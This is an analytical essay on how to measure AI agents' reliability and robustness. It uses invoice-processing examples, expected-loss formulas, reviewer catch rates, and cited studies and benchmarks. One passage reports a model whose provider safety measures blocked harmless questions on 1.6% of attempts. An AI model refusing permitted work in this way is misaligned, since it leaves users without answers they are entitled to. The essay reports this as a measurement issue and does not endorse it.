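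Vandenburgh argues that users should trust a model only if they are in a position to know that its answers are correct. On this account, a belief counts as knowledge only if it could not easily have been wrong, a requirement philosophers call the safety condition. The X-ray model fails this condition because it might have given the same patient a different verdict if the patient had stood slightly differently. Robustness would therefore matter even when a model can achieve a high success rate without it.

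Vandenburgh also sets out the opposing view, that odd clues matter only if they cause errors in practice. This is hard to dispute if the operational profile never changes. A hospital that always positions its patients the same way will see no more mistakes than its records already show. But it may position them differently after it buys a new machine. The hospital can tell which change would be dangerous if it knows that the system relies on shoulder space, but not if it has only an accuracy figure.

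Vandenburgh also points out that a test for a disease found in 2% of patients can be right about 98% of the time by almost never detecting it. This is a good argument against accuracy as a measure, but it doesn't show that reliability and robustness are separate goals, because a failure rate that gave more weight to missed illness would expose the problem.

Grote and colleagues describe a position between these, from the philosopher Buijsman. On this view, a method is reliable for a particular answer if it works across a range of similar circumstances wide enough to rule out a lucky match. Robustness is then reliability over nearby conditions. This is close to what engineers need, although someone still has to decide which conditions are near enough to count.

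### When conditions respond to the system

The formula for X and Y assumes that d does not depend on the company's choice, but introducing a system can change how people behave. Grote and colleagues call this performativity, citing epidemiological models that influence lockdown policy and so alter the epidemic they predict. If customers learn that the new assistant accepts photographs, they may stop using their scanners. The share of disturbed invoices could then rise from 5% to 20%, and the company would have chosen the wrong assistant even though its figures were correct when it collected them.

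An attacker takes this further by choosing the conditions. A fraudster who discovers that X misreads creased invoices will send only creased ones, so for those requests d is 100%. Even X's 40% may be too low, since it is an average over accidental creases and the fraudster can look for a crease that works every time. The relevant failure rate is the highest one among all the conditions that the attacker can produce:

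q_attack = max qᵢ

An attacker can also keep trying. If an altered invoice gets through 1% of the time, a hundred independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success.

A bank can use its count of past frauds to set a budget, but that count reflects the defences the bank had and the flaws criminals knew about. When someone publishes a new trick or the bank blocks an old one, attackers change their methods and the old frequency no longer applies. Avižienis and colleagues mention attempts to model malicious faults with probabilities, but say that engineers usually do this only for accidental faults.

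The difference affects what engineers should test. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, also from 2021, Zhao, Huang and colleagues warn that testers may waste their budget on altered inputs that rarely occur in real use. They propose searching for the ones that users are likely to encounter. This is sensible protection against accidents, but a flaw that ordinary customers trigger once in a million requests would rank low in such a search, and an attacker who found it could trigger it with every request. A company that faces both risks needs to rank its flaws twice, by how often they will occur and by how easily someone could exploit them. The Princeton scores leave out deliberate attacks, so a high score is not evidence of security.

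### Would a capable enough model need neither measure?

Rabanser and colleagues accept the capability objection only at perfect accuracy, which current agents are far from reaching on realistic tasks. They compare it to fairness in classification, where a perfectly accurate classifier must also be fair because it makes no errors that could affect one group more than another. They expect agents to remain short of perfect accuracy because people keep designing harder benchmarks. Short of that point, two equally accurate models can still differ in how predictably they fail.

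This reply concedes too much, because perfect accuracy on a benchmark doesn't guarantee accuracy in conditions the benchmark leaves out. Even if a developer improved X until it never failed on a clean scan, it might still fail on 40% of bad photographs. The objection works only if "accuracy" means accuracy in every condition of use, but then accuracy already includes robustness, and measuring it requires testing in all those conditions.

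In another respect, the reply understates how informative accuracy can be well short of 100%. If a system fails on a fraction q of requests in real use, and a fraction d of all requests come in disturbed conditions, its failure rate in those conditions can't be more than q/d. With an overall failure rate of 0.1% and 5% of requests disturbed, it fails on at most 2% of the disturbed requests. The limit loosens as the conditions get rarer, and a system with the same overall rate could fail every time in a situation that makes up one request in a thousand.

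*Humanity's First Exam* partly supports the objection. Ranking its 18 models by accuracy on one try gives almost the same order as ranking them by the chance of getting all sixteen answers in a family right, with only two pairs of neighbours changing places. Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6 Astra both got 96.8% on one try, and their scores on the stricter measure, 85.8% and 83.4%, are within the margin of error of each other. Both measures come from the same runs, so some agreement is inevitable. Still, a buyer could have used accuracy alone to pick the best model for this kind of question, but would have needed the stricter measure to learn whether that model was good enough for unattended work.

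Some failures are also unrelated to a model's ability. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer on 1.6% of its attempts because the provider's safety measures blocked a harmless question. These refusals lowered its score for whole families from 67.4% to 63.0%. A more capable model with the same safety measures could lose just as much.

The argument from harder benchmarks is weaker than it looks, because it concerns tests rather than jobs. A company that files the same kinds of invoices every year may eventually get a model that hardly ever misfiles one, however badly the model does on new benchmarks. But the company can't learn this from the model's general capability. It would have to run the model repeatedly on its own invoices, including the badly photographed ones. Greater capability might make separate work on robustness unnecessary for such a job, but the company would still need to measure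 the model's reliability.

### When consistency is unwelcome

Rabanser and colleagues also discuss the objection that some parts of reliability, broadly defined, aren't always desirable. A brainstorming tool, for example, should vary its ideas. An agent that always follows the same order of steps is easier to audit but may get stuck when something unexpected happens. In training, a model may have to try unusual approaches to discover better ones.

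They answer that users can weight each measure as they like or leave it out. This is practical, but looking at what the user requires answers the objection more directly. Suppose a café owner wants an AI tool to suggest ten usable names for a new drink, different from yesterday's ten. The tool fails if it repeats the old list or suggests a rival's trademark. Its reliability in the narrow sense is the chance that it meets this requirement, and the owner wants that chance to be high every day. Varied output conflicts with reliability here only if someone measures consistency by comparing the outputs with one another instead of with the requirement.

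The Princeton team's measure of outcome consistency avoids most of this problem because it compares success and failure, not the text of the answers. The objection applies mainly to their measures of steps and order, which make up a third of the consistency score. Leaving those measures out is reasonable unless an auditor has to follow what the agent did.

### What a single score can do

A single number lets a buyer compare many systems quickly and gives developers a target. The best candidate is the expected loss. If condition i makes up a share pᵢ of use, the system fails in it with probability qᵢ, and each failure costs hᵢ, then the average loss per request is

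Σ pᵢqᵢhᵢ

Suppose a misfiled clean scan costs £50 because the company pays the wrong amount, but a failed photograph costs £1 because the assistant returns it to the customer. With 20% of invoices disturbed, X costs about 48p per invoice and Y about £1.61. X is the better choice even though it fails more than twice as often. The weights in this sum depend on the company's circumstances, so another company should expect a different answer.

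Rabanser and colleagues' overall score averages consistency, predictability and robustness with equal weights, which aren't based on any particular use. An agent with scores of 0.9 for consistency, 0.9 for predictability and 0.6 for robustness gets 0.80, the same as an agent with 0.8 on all three. But under the tested changes, the first agent loses 40% of its accuracy on average, while the second loses 20%. Doubling the weight on robustness would lower the first agent's score to 0.75 and leave the second's at 0.80. The researchers recommend looking at the individual measures for this reason. They leave safety out of the average because averaging could hide a rare disaster.

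Even a correctly weighted failure rate can hide which customers the failures affect. At d = 5%, X fails on 2.95% of invoices, and about two-thirds of those failures are on the 5% of invoices that are bad photographs. If the same few customers always send these photographs, X fails on 40% of their invoices.

Robustness alone can be too varied to measure with one number. *AgentPerturb* (2026) describes twelve families of tests, which apply three kinds of alteration to each of four things an agent relies on: the user's words, the written procedure, the context carried over from earlier steps and the descriptions of its tools. Agents rarely questioned an altered input and often passed on corrupted information without checking it. Their main weaknesses differed between task environments, and depended more on what the testers altered than on how they altered it. An agent that copes well with clumsily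 worded requests may therefore do badly when a supplier rewrites a tool's description.

Separate tests can also miss failures that depend on a combination of conditions. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) calls consistency, robustness to wording and tolerance of tool faults "orthogonal" dimensions, but adds that they interact. An agent might recover from a tool fault when the instructions are clear but give up when they are muddled, and testing one change at a time would not reveal this. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), *ReliabilityBench* combines the three into a surface that covers different levels of each, although it tested only two models, on short tasks. A surface is more informative than a single score but takes more testing. Five levels of rewording and five rates of tool faults already make 25 combinations, each of which needs repeated runs.

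Engineers in other fields face the same choice. They can plot how much traffic a network still carries as more of its links fail, but Strigini notes that it remains an open question which single number, if any, could usefully replace that curve. One system may recover faster from a moderate shock while another survives a more extreme one. A robustness score can also be unfair. An interface so clear that its operators rarely make mistakes has less need to tolerate them, but it would score lower in a test that injected mistakes at a standard rate.

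A workable compromise is to set a limit for each property that matters and use a single score only to choose among the systems that pass. A system then can't make up for a dangerous weakness by scoring well on other properties. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies set minimum levels of consistency and safety before they move an agent from a closed trial to real customers. Avižienis and colleagues similarly hold that a specification should state how frequent and severe failures may be, for named classes of faults and a given environment. Limits don't prevent gaming, however, and Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could raise their scores without fixing the causes of failure.

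### How the requirement depends on who checks

An agent needs more reliability the more it works on its own. Rabanser and colleagues note that coding assistants became popular despite imperfect reliability because people review their suggestions. If an agent fails on a fraction q of its tasks and a reviewer catches a share r of the failures, the share that gets through is

q(1 − r)

If an agent fails on 10% of its tasks and a reviewer catches nine in ten of those failures, bad work gets through on 1% of tasks. Without a reviewer, the agent would have to fail on no more than 1% of its tasks to match that.

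Air Canada's chatbot, which Rabanser and colleagues describe, had no such reviewer. It told a customer that he could buy a full-price ticket to a family funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused the refund. It argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and that the customer should have checked the information elsewhere. The tribunal rejected these arguments and ordered the airline to pay damages. The airline had in effect treated the customer as its reviewer, although he had no reason to think the answer needed checking.

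A reviewer can also change which system is the better choice. Suppose that the company hires a clerk who catches 90% of mistakes on clean scans but only half of those on bad photographs, which are hard for people to read too. With 5% of invoices disturbed, the failures that get past the clerk are

X: 0.95 × 1% × 0.1 + 0.05 × 40% × 0.5 = 1.10%

Y: 0.95 × 4% × 0.1 + 0.05 × 4% × 0.5 = 0.48%

X fails less often than Y when each works alone, but the clerk does better with Y because more of Y's mistakes are on invoices that the clerk can read. If the clerk recognised bad photographs as risky and caught 99% of the mistakes on them, X would be the better choice, at 0.12% against 0.38% for Y. The company therefore can't set the level it requires of the assistant until it knows which mistakes its staff will notice.

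Many arrangements fall between full review and none. A shop might let an agent pay refunds of up to £20 by itself and send larger ones to a manager, or let it take any action that someone can undo the next day. A strict limit on the failure rate matters most for actions that nobody reviews and nobody can reverse.

Grote and colleagues add that the person is often an expert with their own evidence, such as a doctor who has examined the patient. The doctor must decide how much weight to give the model when the two disagree, and may do worse by trusting it too much or too little. A model's failure rate doesn't show whether it improves the doctor's decisions. They discuss randomised trials like those for drugs as the ideal way to find out, although such trials raise methodological problems when the treatment is a machine learning model.
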